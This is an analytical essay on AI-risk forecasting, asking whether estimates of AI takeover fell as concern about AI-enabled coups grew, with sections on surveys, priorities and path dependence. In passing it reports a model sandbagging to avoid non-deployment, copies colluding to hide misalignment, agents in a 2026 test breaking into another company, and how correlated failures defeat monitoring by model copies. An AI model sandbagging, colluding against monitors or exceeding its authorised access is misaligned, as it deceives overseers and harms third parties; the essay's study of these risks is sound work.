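The five older estimates of takeover are 5%, 10%, 22%, 24% and 25%, and the three newer ones are 10%, 10% and 35%. The median fell from 22% to 10%, while the mean rose slightly, from about 17% to about 18%. The medians suggest that concern about takeover declined and the means suggest that it didn't, but with so few people, neither is much evidence. All three newer figures also fall well inside the range of individual answers within Samotsvety alone.

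Comparing pairs of estimates can be even more misleading, because the apparent trend depends on which two people are compared. Ord in 2020 and Davidson in 2025 both put takeover at 10%, but Ord probably had at most 2% for an AI-powered dictatorship, while Davidson has 10% for a coup. If these were one person's estimates, coup risk would seem to have been added to takeover risk. Christiano in 2023 had 22% for takeover and 24% for other failures, and the commenter has 10% and 40%. That would look like reallocation, since the totals are close (46% and 50%) but the takeover estimate is less than half as large. Ngo's 24% and Shlegeris's 35% would look like growing concern about takeover.

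Takeover's share seems lower in the newer breakdowns (a half and a fifth) than in the older ones (between about half and four fifths). Some of that difference comes from the categories. Davidson's half compares takeover only with coups. The nearest equivalent for Christiano leaves out deaths from war and terrorism and compares takeover (22%) with his other irreversible failures (15%), which gives takeover 59%. That is about nine points above Davidson's share, and neither of them trusted his numbers much. The commenter's share is much lower, but it could be 60% if futures run by AI make up half of the 40%.

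New labels can't easily explain one difference between the newer and older estimates. Davidson rates a human power grab in a single country as likely as AI takeover, and the commenter rates their mixed category four times as likely. Among the older forecasters, only Christiano clearly gave failures without a takeover about as much weight as takeover, though the 2021 survey's average came close. But Davidson and the commenter may have been unusual from the start, because people who think a risk is likely are more likely to study it and publish a number for it. Davidson had spent much of his time on coups, and the commenter was joining a discussion of gradual disempowerment.

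None of the newer figures can be matched with an older one from the same person, so we cannot tell from them whether learning about power grabs lowered anyone's estimate of AI takeover.

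## Did those who gave estimates at two dates lower the takeover part?

Comparing forecasters with their own earlier estimates removes the differences between people. Three well-known writers had given numerical estimates of AI risk by March 2023 and later revisited the question: the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In these later statements, none cited worry about human power grabs as a reason to lower his estimate of AI takeover. Only Alexander's figure clearly fell, and he is sceptical about coups. But none estimated the probability of power grabs separately, so it is hard to say where any new probability came from.

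### A revision from before the surge

Estimates of takeover were already changing before many people worried about coups. In an April 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, three years before Forethought's coup report, he added a note raising his estimate to over 10%.

He reached the 5% by giving probabilities to six premises and multiplying them. In the same draft, he said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit all six. That makes 7% at most, so those scenarios can't explain the whole rise. He also gave a range of 0.1% to 40%, so both of his figures were well within what he already considered reasonable.

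One critic of the draft argued that most safety researchers at the leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10%. Carlsmith replied that this didn't fit well with what he had heard from specialists. His second estimate is closer to the critic's, but he doesn't explain the change in his short note. A forecaster's estimate of takeover can change by five points or more without any new category, so a later change of that size shouldn't count as reallocation without an explanation.

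### Two estimates with no clear change

In 2020, Ord put existential risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. His February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, gave no new numbers. He said that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". Rounding that coarse would probably hide a fall from 10% to 7%.

He did think that AI risk had changed a lot, in both directions. He had written the book with the leading systems of 2019 in mind, which were agents that learned to win games. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which don't inherently pursue goals, so the classic scenario no longer directly applied. Language models had also read a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining difficulty was to make them care about human values, not to teach them what those values are. And because they learn from human text,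 their abilities might level off near the human level. The race to build advanced AI now involved the largest companies on Earth, which he found very worrying, but governments had started to pay attention. He summed up the changes as mixed for language models, bad for racing and good for governance, and didn't include human power grabs among them.

In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord described four main scenarios: AI takeover, human takeover, gradual disempowerment, and weapons that people build with AI advice, such as engineered viruses. He said he didn't know which posed the most risk. In his book, by contrast, he had focused on AI seizing control of the future because he found it "the most plausible existential risk from AI", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

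So he no longer ranks takeover clearly first, but this could have happened with or without a drop in his estimate for it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he now considered all four scenarios equally likely. If takeover were still at 10%, the four would add up to 40%, more than twice the 1 in 6 that he gave in 2020 for all existential risks together, so the change would be mostly addition. If he had instead divided the original 10% among the four, takeover would be down to 2.5%, and the change would be reallocation. Both illustrations are too simple, because his 2020 table already had a separate 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and some of the probability for AI-designed viruses would presumably come from there.

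Ord seems more likely to have treated power grabs as an additional risk than to have lowered his estimate of AI takeover because of them. He told his host that the two kinds of takeover are closely connected, since an AI that could take over by itself could also do so for a person who asked it to. If he reasoned this way, he had no obvious reason to lower one risk when he noticed the other. He also thought that one of the reassuring changes from 2024 had partly reversed. Companies had started training language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and this was making them behave more like agents again. He described tests in which a model deliberately did badly because it had read that a high score would stop its makers from deploying it. None of this suggests that he had become less worried about AI takeover, but he gave no new figure.

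MacAskill's case is similar, but his starting point is even less certain. His earlier figure, 3%, comes from a rough list of other people's estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023). The post presents them as estimates of the risk of human extinction, but says that at least one answers a somewhat different question. It also gives Christiano's estimate as 10–20%. The next month, Christiano published separate estimates of 20% for most people dying and 46% for any irreversible failure. He may not have changed his mind in those weeks, but his estimate would seem to have more than doubled if the March figure were compared with the 46%, and hardly changed if it were compared with the 20%.

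In a later online comment, MacAskill said that he had put existential risk from AI at 1–10% on the 80,000 Hours podcast, "though it depends on what exactly you mean by that". His earlier estimate was 3%, so it may have stayed the same, risen as much as threefold or fallen by as much as two thirds. In the same comment, he described takeover risk as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". He was describing an outlook he shares with several other people, including some he considers more pessimistic than himself, so the 40% doesn't show that his own estimate rose.

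His reasons are more informative than his numbers. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours why he had started to work on problems other than AI takeover. He was looking for neglected challenges "in the same ballpark of importance" as takeover, he had seen how influential the early work on misalignment became, and he thought the new problems suited someone with a background in philosophy. None of these is a reason to think takeover less likely. He had also come to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, which would, if anything, raise an estimate of takeover by a fixed date.

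The reason he gave for being more optimistic about takeover than some of his colleagues was that he expected slower progress once AI fully automates AI research. His best guess is that a single year will then bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, while others expect ten or more. He thought this difference might account for much of the disagreement, though he still gave the much larger jumps a 10–20% chance. If he came to expect faster progress, his estimate of takeover would presumably rise, whatever he thought about coups.

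He treats power grabs as a further problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover and "power-concentrating mechanisms" as separate challenges, and his comment mentions human coups among the "other existential-level challenges". He combined the two kinds of problem in another comment, where he imagined someone who puts AI takeover at 90% and thinks that other problems would remove half of the remaining value. This person expects to get 5% of what the future could be worth (half of 10%). If she then learns about coups and decides that the other problems would remove 60% of the remaining value, the 5% falls to 4%, but the 90% doesn't change because coups only worsen the futures without a takeover.

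The 90% isn't MacAskill's own figure, and he was making a point about how to divide effort between problems. Still, a forecaster who thinks this way will tend to add a new risk without lowering the estimates for other risks. This fits what MacAskill says about power grabs better than reallocation does, but his figures are too vague to confirm it.

### An estimate that fell

In March 2023 Alexander put the risk at "around 33%", though he said he went back and forth more than he could justify. In 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate the human population. He calls this 20% his p(doom), so his estimate of takeover appears to have fallen by about 13 points.

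But the 20% is only the first part of the later estimate. If those AI systems don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential. The AI might be partly misaligned, it might be aligned to "a regime with abhorrent values", or a bioweapon or nuclear war might come first. Since 30% of the remaining 80% is 24%, his total is 44%. The earlier 33% is above the 20% but below the 44%, so whether he seems to have become more optimistic depends on which later figure is used.

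He probably did not move the 13 points to power grabs, because he thinks coups are fairly unlikely. A corporate coup seems implausible to him when he imagines the details, because the chief executive would need help from the alignment team and from security staff whose job is to notice unauthorised changes. He compares it to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He finds a government coup scarier, but thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and prevent it. Even if a coup succeeded, he thinks things would probably go fine, since a dictator who is completely secure in a world of plenty has no reason to be brutal unless he is a sadist. Elsewhere in the post he classes dictatorship as a "sub-existential" catastrophe, so he would leave most successful coups out of the total.

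Some of the fall could be relabelling. One of the pessimistic stories in his 2023 post had AI systems that "surpass us more and more until we stop being relevant". The 2026 version counts AI that sidelines people without killing them as partial misalignment, which is part of the 24%. If such cases made up 13 of those 24 points, his estimate of AI takeover in the broad sense would still be 33%. But 13 points would be more than half of a category that also covers dictators, plagues and nuclear war, so relabelling probably explains only part of the change. He doesn't divide the 24% any further, so the size of that part is unknown.

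His views on alignment could easily explain the rest. He thinks the 20% would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. His reasons for optimism include how friendly language models have turned out to be, and the hope that millions of AI researchers, each about as good as the best human ones, could solve alignment before any AI is able to take over. He already relied on that hope in 2023. He doesn't say why his figure has fallen since then, so it is only a plausible guess that a better opinion of current safety work lowered it.

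Alexander also admits that his number doesn't always follow his reasons. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to pause AI development in time, and says this should arguably lower his p(doom) to about 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in futures that would have gone well anyway, and that a pause mostly delays the danger. But he concedes that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. A forecaster who rounds 18% up to 20% to avoid complaints about false precision could also have moved a point or two from takeover to coups without anyone noticing.

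### Changes in overall estimates

The comparison needs dated figures from both periods, so it leaves out Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project. But an argument he made to 80,000 Hours in September 2025 shows how a forecaster could lower her estimate of takeover and raise her estimate of power grabs at the same time. If only one to five companies lead the field, and each runs a million copies of its one to three smartest systems, then roughly ten "minds" will decide almost everything. He says nobody can currently choose the values of those minds, because nobody has solved alignment. If someone solved it, the same ten minds would still decide almost everything, but a few people could choose their values. A forecaster who expected this would change both estimates because of progress in alignment, not because of anything she had read about coups.

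Other people have published large changes in their overall estimates. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports a rise from 3.38% in a little over a year, although one copy of the earlier article gives 2.76% in its title. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a fall from 5% to about 1% in a couple of years, and a reader complained that the considerations it listed didn't explain the drop. Neither change shows whether the takeover part fell, because both are changes in the total. Robins's first estimate also dates from June 2025, two months after the coup report came out, so even a full breakdown would not include an estimate from before the report.

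Repeated surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, and their results are easy to misread. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an online collection of AI statistics, says that the median researcher's estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. But in March 2023, Astral Codex Ten had already given the median in Katja Grace's survey of machine learning researchers as "5 - 10%". That range could come from asking the question in more than one way, in which case the apparent doubling might only be a switch from one wording to the other.

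A median can also double when almost nobody has changed their mind, because people tend to give round numbers. If 501 researchers answer 5% and 500 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Real answers vary more, but the median could still jump if many people chose 5% or 10%.

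Even if the figure really doubled, that wouldn't show how estimates of takeover changed, because the figure isn't split by cause. Researchers might have added five points for human power grabs or doubled their estimate of takeover, as Carlsmith had. The February 2026 summit survey doesn't show how probable respondents thought takeover was either, because they ranked causes by priority, and a ranking can stay the same even if every probability doubles.

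### The count

| Case | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Separate figure for power grabs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% for unaligned AI (2020) | Not "moved that far" (2024); unsure which of four scenarios is largest (2025) | None | Undecidable, leaning towards addition |
| MacAskill | 3% (listed in 2023) | 1–10% for AI as a whole (2025) | None | Undecidable, leaning towards addition |
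| Alexander | About 33% (2023) | 20% for elimination by AI, 24% for other permanent losses (2026) | None | Undecidable; possibly some relabelling |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 5% (median) | 10% (median) | None | Undecidable |

None of the four cases can be clearly classified as reallocation, addition, carving out or relabelling. Ord's and MacAskill's cases lean towards addition because of what they said about the risks rather than their numbers.

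Three people are also too few to show what forecasters in general did. If 30% of all forecasters had lowered takeover to make room for power grabs, a random sample of three would include none of them about a third of the time. Even if half had, the sample would include none of them one time in eight. These three are also far from a random sample. MacAskill works at Forethought, which published the coup report, and he describes Ord as closely involved there. They had more reason than most people to take power grabs seriously, and probably heard many of the same arguments.

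Published second estimates are also a skewed sample, because people are more likely to post when their number has changed. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasters lowered their estimate of AI takeover to make room for power grabs and 80 left it alone. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second publish an update, readers will see ten lowered estimates and eight unchanged ones, and conclude that most forecasters lowered theirs.

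That bias alone would make the absence of any clear reallocation mildly surprising, but there is also a bias in the other direction. Someone who loses interest in takeover and starts working on coups may never publish another takeover estimate, and well-known writers may keep repeating a familiar number long after they no longer fully believe it. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, and correcting for them would require unpublished estimates from people who had no reason to write a post.

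## Did priorities and effort shift, and for what reasons?

Many people who work on AI risk now want more work on human power grabs. There is better evidence for this shift than for any change in their estimates of how likely AI takeover is, and the shift doesn't imply that those estimates changed. A forecaster can decide that the next grant should go to preventing coups without changing her estimate of AI takeover.

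People in this field usually choose between problems by asking how important each one is, how much extra work would help, and how neglected it is. Probability is only one part of importance. Suppose that every doubling of the effort spent on a risk prevents the same fraction of it. The value of one more unit of effort is then proportional to

(probability × harm) / (effort already spent)

Our forecaster puts AI takeover at 20% and power grabs at 10%. If the two would do equal harm, and preventing takeover already gets ten times as much effort, the next unit of effort would do five times as much good if spent on preventing power grabs. It would still do more good there if she put power grabs at 3%, and equal good at 2%. This calculation is crude, because the first few people in a field may achieve a great deal or nothing at all.

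### What specialists wanted in February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leading people in existential risk and AI safety. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more, which raised the mean.

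The organisers didn't ask respondents to divide this risk by cause, and the total may not include coups. One respondent took "disempowerment" to mean that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values survived. Another wouldn't count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence. A dictatorship leaves at least one human in control, so someone using either definition could worry a lot about coups and still leave many of them out of their estimate.

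The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or less effort into each risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more or much more effort. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a very small lean towards less effort. If eight people who wanted slightly less had chosen the middle option, the average would have been about zero.

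The average also hides a disagreement between people who expected AGI by 2032, who leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later, who leaned substantially towards less. Respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of total risk, so the disagreement may partly reflect different risk estimates. But the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. People who expect AGI later may instead think that alignment researchers have enough time.

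Some respondents gave reasons that had little to do with probability. One focused mainly on which issues seemed most neglected. Another wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. A third wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian risks because those agencies might cause them.

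Jan Kulveit, lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected to presenting the survey answers as the views of the field's leaders. He thought the organisers had selected attendees partly for agreement with effective altruism and the research hubs close to it, and guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Well-known people had also written memos recommending more work on human takeovers, and the organisers had put some of these on the reading list. He thought the survey mostly amplified views that a few central people already held.

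One of the organisers agreed that the agenda included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos emphasised it, and that some people answered after reading them. But attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and some of those the organisers had first highlighted received fewer votes. The organiser also thought that many attendees had formed their views well before the event and had probably answered before seeing the memos. Comparing early and late answers would help settle this, but the organiser didn't have full data on what each person had read before answering.

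Another commenter was more concerned that the strongest critics of the prevailing view might be missing, and named five groups that a representative meeting would include. One was the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where people tend to be very pessimistic about AI takeover. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups had decent representation. If the MIRI circle was poorly represented, the survey probably understated support for work on takeover.

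Kulveit also guessed that the −0.14 reflected an ambiguity in the question, which didn't say whether total effort was fixed. Respondents who thought it could grow may have voted for more of everything, and one did write that all the issues deserved much more support. Those who thought it was fixed could vote for more work on coups only by voting for less of something else. Misaligned takeover was an obvious place to cut, since so much effort already went there. The second group's answers would therefore resemble a fall in takeover's share of total risk, not in the absolute risk of takeover.

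MacAskill ran a much smaller poll at the summit. He asked attendees to rank nine areas by where they would place one highly capable person who could work productively on any of them, and sixteen people answered. Human power concentration came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risk came fifth.

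MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed by who chose to reply. He combined the rankings with Borda scores, which give each area points for its position on every list, so an area can win without being anyone's first choice. If half of the respondents had ranked AI takeover first and half fifth, and all had ranked power concentration second, power concentration would have scored higher. The poll therefore shows that power concentration ranked high on many lists, but not that most respondents thought it the bigger danger.

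### How much effort each risk gets

MacAskill suggested that part of the shift was a correction. He guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into extreme human power concentration, after adjusting for quality. Using the formula above with a ratio of 100, our forecaster would get more from the next unit of work on power grabs than on AI safety as long as she gave power grabs a probability above 0.2%. Anyone who accepts even the lower end of his guess can justify a large shift without changing any of their probabilities.

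The few available figures fit the claim that power concentration is neglected. In her 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar wrote that she knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. These figures describe a single moment, so they don't show how fast the effort had grown.

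It also isn't always clear which risk a project addresses. An alignment audit, in which testers search an AI system for hidden goals, can uncover a goal the system picked up by accident or one that an executive planted. MacAskill's ratio would shrink if half of the money spent on audits counted towards power concentration.

80,000 Hours gave power concentration its "highest priority" rating but kept AI takeover as its top-rated problem, so it added the new concern without demoting the old one. The new rating was based partly on the older concern, because some of the dynamics that could help misaligned AI seize power could also help the humans who control AI. Hadshar advised most readers to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the field was young and clumsy efforts could backfire by giving ideas to people who want power. The high rating therefore didn't mean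 that the organisation wanted to move large numbers of people out of alignment.

### Hutchinson's explanation

In May 2026, Hutchinson tried to explain why longtermists, who care above all about the very long-run future, had become more interested in risks that probably wouldn't cause extinction. She had found little written about why, so she asked people, and three of the reasons they gave were changes in the world.

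The first reason was that alignment looked more promising. Ten years earlier, it had seemed possible that AI wouldn't understand human goals at all. Now a language model can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When its goals differ from the user's, they are usually easy to recognise. For example, it may cheat in order to finish a task. More people were also working on alignment, so each additional person might contribute less.

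The second was the pace of progress. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to plan how to use it to take power. If progress were very slow, governments could adapt. At a medium pace, a few people can see what is coming and prepare to exploit it before institutions catch up.

The third was American government. Hutchinson described the federal administration as unusually opposed to safety legislation, which makes it easier for company heads to gather power, and as less respectful of the separation of powers.

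But Hutchinson also listed causes that could have changed people's views without justifying the change. The upheaval on OpenAI's board had made power-seeking by AI company leaders vivid and frightening, even to people who should have expected it. American politics had become more divided, which made protecting democracy feel urgent. And many people who doubt that AI will kill everyone still fear concentrated power, so anyone building a broad coalition has a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise that risk. She suspected that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist". She moved somewhat towards the newer risks but still wasn't sure they were comparable to AI takeover.

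She mainly doubted that the effects of a power grab would be permanent. Extinction lasts forever, but most attempts to shape the distant future lose their effect within decades or centuries. Dictators die, for example, and new technology upsets the balance of power. She accepted that AI might change this by keeping a ruler alive indefinitely, but AI would also bring an unusual amount of new technology.

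MacAskill replied that AI takeover isn't mainly an extinction risk either. He thought humans would survive past 2100 in more than half of the futures in which AI disempowers them, and perhaps in 80% or more. Current civilisation uses roughly one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems that cared even slightly about keeping some people alive would be enough. He concluded that both kinds of takeover are about who guides the future. Another commenter found the arguments for extinction quite compelling. If MacAskill is right, longtermists lose one reason to give AI takeover special attention, but takeover is no less likely.

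### Could a human takeover be worse?

Davidson went further in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a rough research note from January 2025. He compared how bad the two outcomes would be if they happened, and leaned towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compared an average AI system with an average person. Developers reward AI for being honest and kind and can monitor it closely in training, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people. But an AI that seized power would probably have worse values than the average system, since its training had already failed in one respect. It could still have learned some good values if obedience is harder to instil than kindness. A human takeover would select for ruthless people, who might also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson also thought an AI capable of taking over would be less likely than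 a human dictator to make enormous mistakes, though he noted that a dictator who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well.

Suppose our forecaster thinks an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy 80% of the future's value, while a human takeover has a 10% chance and would destroy 40%. She then expects to lose 16% of that value to AI takeover and 4% to human takeover. If Davidson convinces her that a human takeover would also destroy 80%, her expected loss from it doubles to 8%. That gives her a good reason to put more effort into preventing human takeover, though neither probability has changed.

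Many readers disagreed with Davidson's *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. One replied that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, since almost no competent person wants to kill everyone and nobody can predict the goals of an AI that has escaped its training. Another answered that no human has ever had enough power to do without other people. Hitler needed followers, this reader argued, but a dictator who could replace everyone with AI would not. A third thought Davidson's own arguments made human takeover look better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty.

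The readers also disagreed about whether the field had overlooked the question. One called it a blind spot. Another said that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk had often discussed it, and recalled that several people had concluded a human takeover would probably be better.

The objection that matters most for probabilities came from a reader who argued that AI's values affect both sides of the calculation. If alignment is hard, AI takeover is more likely and also worse when it happens. Davidson replied that he was only asking how bad takeover would be. That is a fair description of his note, but a forecaster who accepts his conclusion because today's models seem kind should probably also think them less likely to seize power. One who accepts it because power-hungry people are cruel has no such reason. The reasons for shifting effort therefore affect the two probabilities differently:

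| Reason for shifting effort | Probability of AI takeover | Probability of a human power grab | Other effect on priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment looks more promising | Lower | Possibly higher, since plotters need obedient AI | – |
| More people work on alignment | Slightly lower | Little change | Each extra alignment researcher adds less |
| AI progress is continuous and medium-fast | Unclear | Higher | – |
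| US government is in a worse state | Same or higher | Higher | – |
| Dictators might be worse than AI rulers | Same, unless the reason is that AI seems kind | Same | Preventing a coup is worth more |
| Coalition appeal and deference | No reason to change | No reason to change | People say that power grabs matter more |

Only the first gives a forecaster a strong reason to lower her estimate of AI takeover, and most of the debate about it came after Hutchinson wrote.

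### Does alignment really look more promising?

In July 2026, Boaz Barak made a detailed case for some optimism in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory. Barak is affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI but was giving his own views. He considered a gradual AI takeover, like the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, less likely than he once might have, though he couldn't rule it out and expected to see warning signs first.

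His main reason was what he called bounded misalignment. Current models lie, cheat and disobey, but usually in ways related to the task. A model might satisfy the wording of a request but ignore its purpose, or break an obvious rule to finish the task. He thought models generally don't pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of their own.

If he is right, developers can use one copy of a model to monitor another. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of bad behaviour. If their mistakes are independent, five monitors will all miss the same case only about 0.03% of the time. But if something makes all of them fail together in 5% of cases, adding more monitors will never get the failure rate below 5%. If every copy secretly shares a goal, adding monitors provides no extra protection.

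A commenter replied that a failure can be closely related to the task and still be dangerous. In the standard example, an AI told to maximise profits takes power from its creators because power helps it make money. The commenter expected AI to turn against people whenever its goals differ slightly from theirs, it has a good opportunity, and no trained-in restraint such as honesty stops it. Today's agents rarely get good opportunities, but much more powerful agents running large parts of a company would. Similarly, an employee who occasionally puts their own career ahead of the company does little harm, but the company would be much more careful about choosing someone to run everything.

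Barak answered that he cared about misalignment that would make monitoring fail. Companies regularly ask one copy of a model to check another, though a professor wouldn't ask one twin to supervise the other's exam. This works because each copy mostly does its assigned task. He said he would worry if models developed lasting goals that stayed the same in every role, or if companies deployed AI as a single entity that remembers everything instead of many agents with limited information. When another reader mentioned cases of one copy telling another to hide evidence of misalignment, he replied that monitors can still catch such cases because collusion isn't widespread.

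The commenter worried about what an AI would do with a good opportunity, while Barak was mostly describing whether people can still catch it. Both could be right about current models. A forecaster who accepts Barak's argument should lower her estimate of takeover somewhat, but less if she expects companies to give AI more memory and independence.

Probability taken away from AI takeover doesn't necessarily move to coups. Barak was very concerned about concentrated power, but if advanced AI ended badly, his best guess was a "hot mess", in which several smaller failures combine. For example, job losses, a terrorist attack and secret military AI projects might together lead to an unplanned war. A breakdown by cause would put much of that under war or "other". He also warned that work on one risk can make another worse. Restricting the best AI to a few trusted organisations might stop terrorists,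 but it would give those organisations the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

Over the summer, several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had done things they were not authorised to do. In the best-known case, a large group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any human knowing. OpenAI later gave outsiders access to information about the attack. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer.

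These incidents are relevant to the claim that alignment looks more promising, but people drew different lessons from them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* described the attack as a "textbook-perfect example" of AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. That description fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment, since the agents' goal was related to their task. It fits his critic's reply at least as well, because that goal still led them to attack another company.

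The incident is harder to reconcile with the hope that copies of a model will check each other. Over half of the more than a thousand agents involved actively joined the attack. They coordinated through channels their developers hadn't intended, and some cited their peers as a reason to carry on. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that agents which are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and that misalignment arising during a task may spread across copies. But these agents were working on similar tasks and exchanging messages. Barak was defending monitors with separate instructions and different information, which could still have reported the other agents. The incident is better evidence that developers need to keep monitors separate than that monitoring can't work.

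In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considered the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and preferred the dry style of an air-crash report to talk of agents sacrificing themselves. If the main failure was a badly secured test, a company could fix much of it with ordinary engineering, and the incident would be weaker evidence about the goals of more capable AI. However, a takeover could also begin with a badly secured system.

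How much a forecaster should change her estimate of AI takeover depends on how much more likely she thinks such an incident is in futures with a takeover than in futures without one. If it is equally likely in both, her estimate should stay at 20%. If it is one and a half times as likely with a takeover, she should raise her estimate to about 27%, and if it is three times as likely, to about 43%. Incidents like this were probably fairly likely either way, because companies were giving capable agents a lot of freedom, so the rise should be modest. Someone who had been confident that AI agents would stay within their limits should raise her estimate more.

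Several people said their views had changed, but mostly without giving numbers. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. According to a reader's summary, she thought that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation that their company didn't control. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not an estimate that it will take over. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes a change of mind about what will probably happen and when, and says that AI is already out of control. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes becoming much more confident that AI companies need outside regulation, which the writer already believed before the attack.

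Robins, whose overall estimate had risen sharply since 2025, did give numbers after the incidents. Robins had become more optimistic that developers would stop a rogue superintelligence in time, but still put the chance at only 30%. The optimism came from the flurry of interest among governments and AI companies, and because it now seemed more likely that dangers would emerge gradually. The same incident can raise a person's estimate of how often AI misbehaves and lower their estimate of how often people fail to respond, so its effect on even one person's estimate of the probability of takeover isn't obvious.

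The wider public mostly discovered estimates that were already familiar in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic in September, after a researcher's resignation post led millions of people to learn that specialists routinely put the odds of AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

The incidents strengthened an existing priority for 80,000 Hours, which wrote in *'Warning shots' for AI* that it had considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and that once-theoretical arguments were "now being borne out by reality". The summit survey, MacAskill's poll and Hutchinson's post all date from before July. Some people who wanted slightly less work on misaligned takeover in February might have answered differently in September, particularly if they had expected alignment to go well.

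## What does each pattern imply about path dependence?

A sceptic might suspect that people who study AI risk worry most about AI takeover because they worried about it first, and that they added each later risk on top of their takeover estimate without checking whether that estimate was still right. That would make their estimates path-dependent. The idea comes from economics, where people have argued since the 1980s about how to distinguish outcomes that depended on earlier events from those that would have happened anyway.

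### Keyboards and urns

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the keyboard. Christopher Sholes arrived at a layout close to QWERTY around 1870, while trying to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. By the mid-1890s better engineering was removing that problem, but typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists could already use them, and typists learned QWERTY because employers already had the machines. Manufacturers adopted the layout because they could change their keyboards cheaply, whereas typists could not easily change their habits.

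David thought the industry had settled on the wrong layout. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, claimed more cautiously that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, random events can lock an economy into one that is "not necessarily efficient". Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs. QWERTY's continued use can't settle the question, because people would keep using a good or a bad layout once everyone had learned it. Similarly, if an estimate of the probability of AI takeover has stayed at 20% for five years, that doesn't show whether 20% is a good estimate.

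*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes results that depend only on which events occurred from results that also depend on their order. For example, jurors who announce their votes in turn might consider only how many earlier jurors voted guilty, or also who spoke first. Page reserves "path dependence" for cases where the order matters and calls the other kind "phat dependence", because "phat" is an anagram of "path".

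His main example of path dependence is an urn with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After three maroon draws and one brown, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, whatever order the draws came in. Yet luck in the early draws can leave the urn mostly maroon or mostly brown for good.

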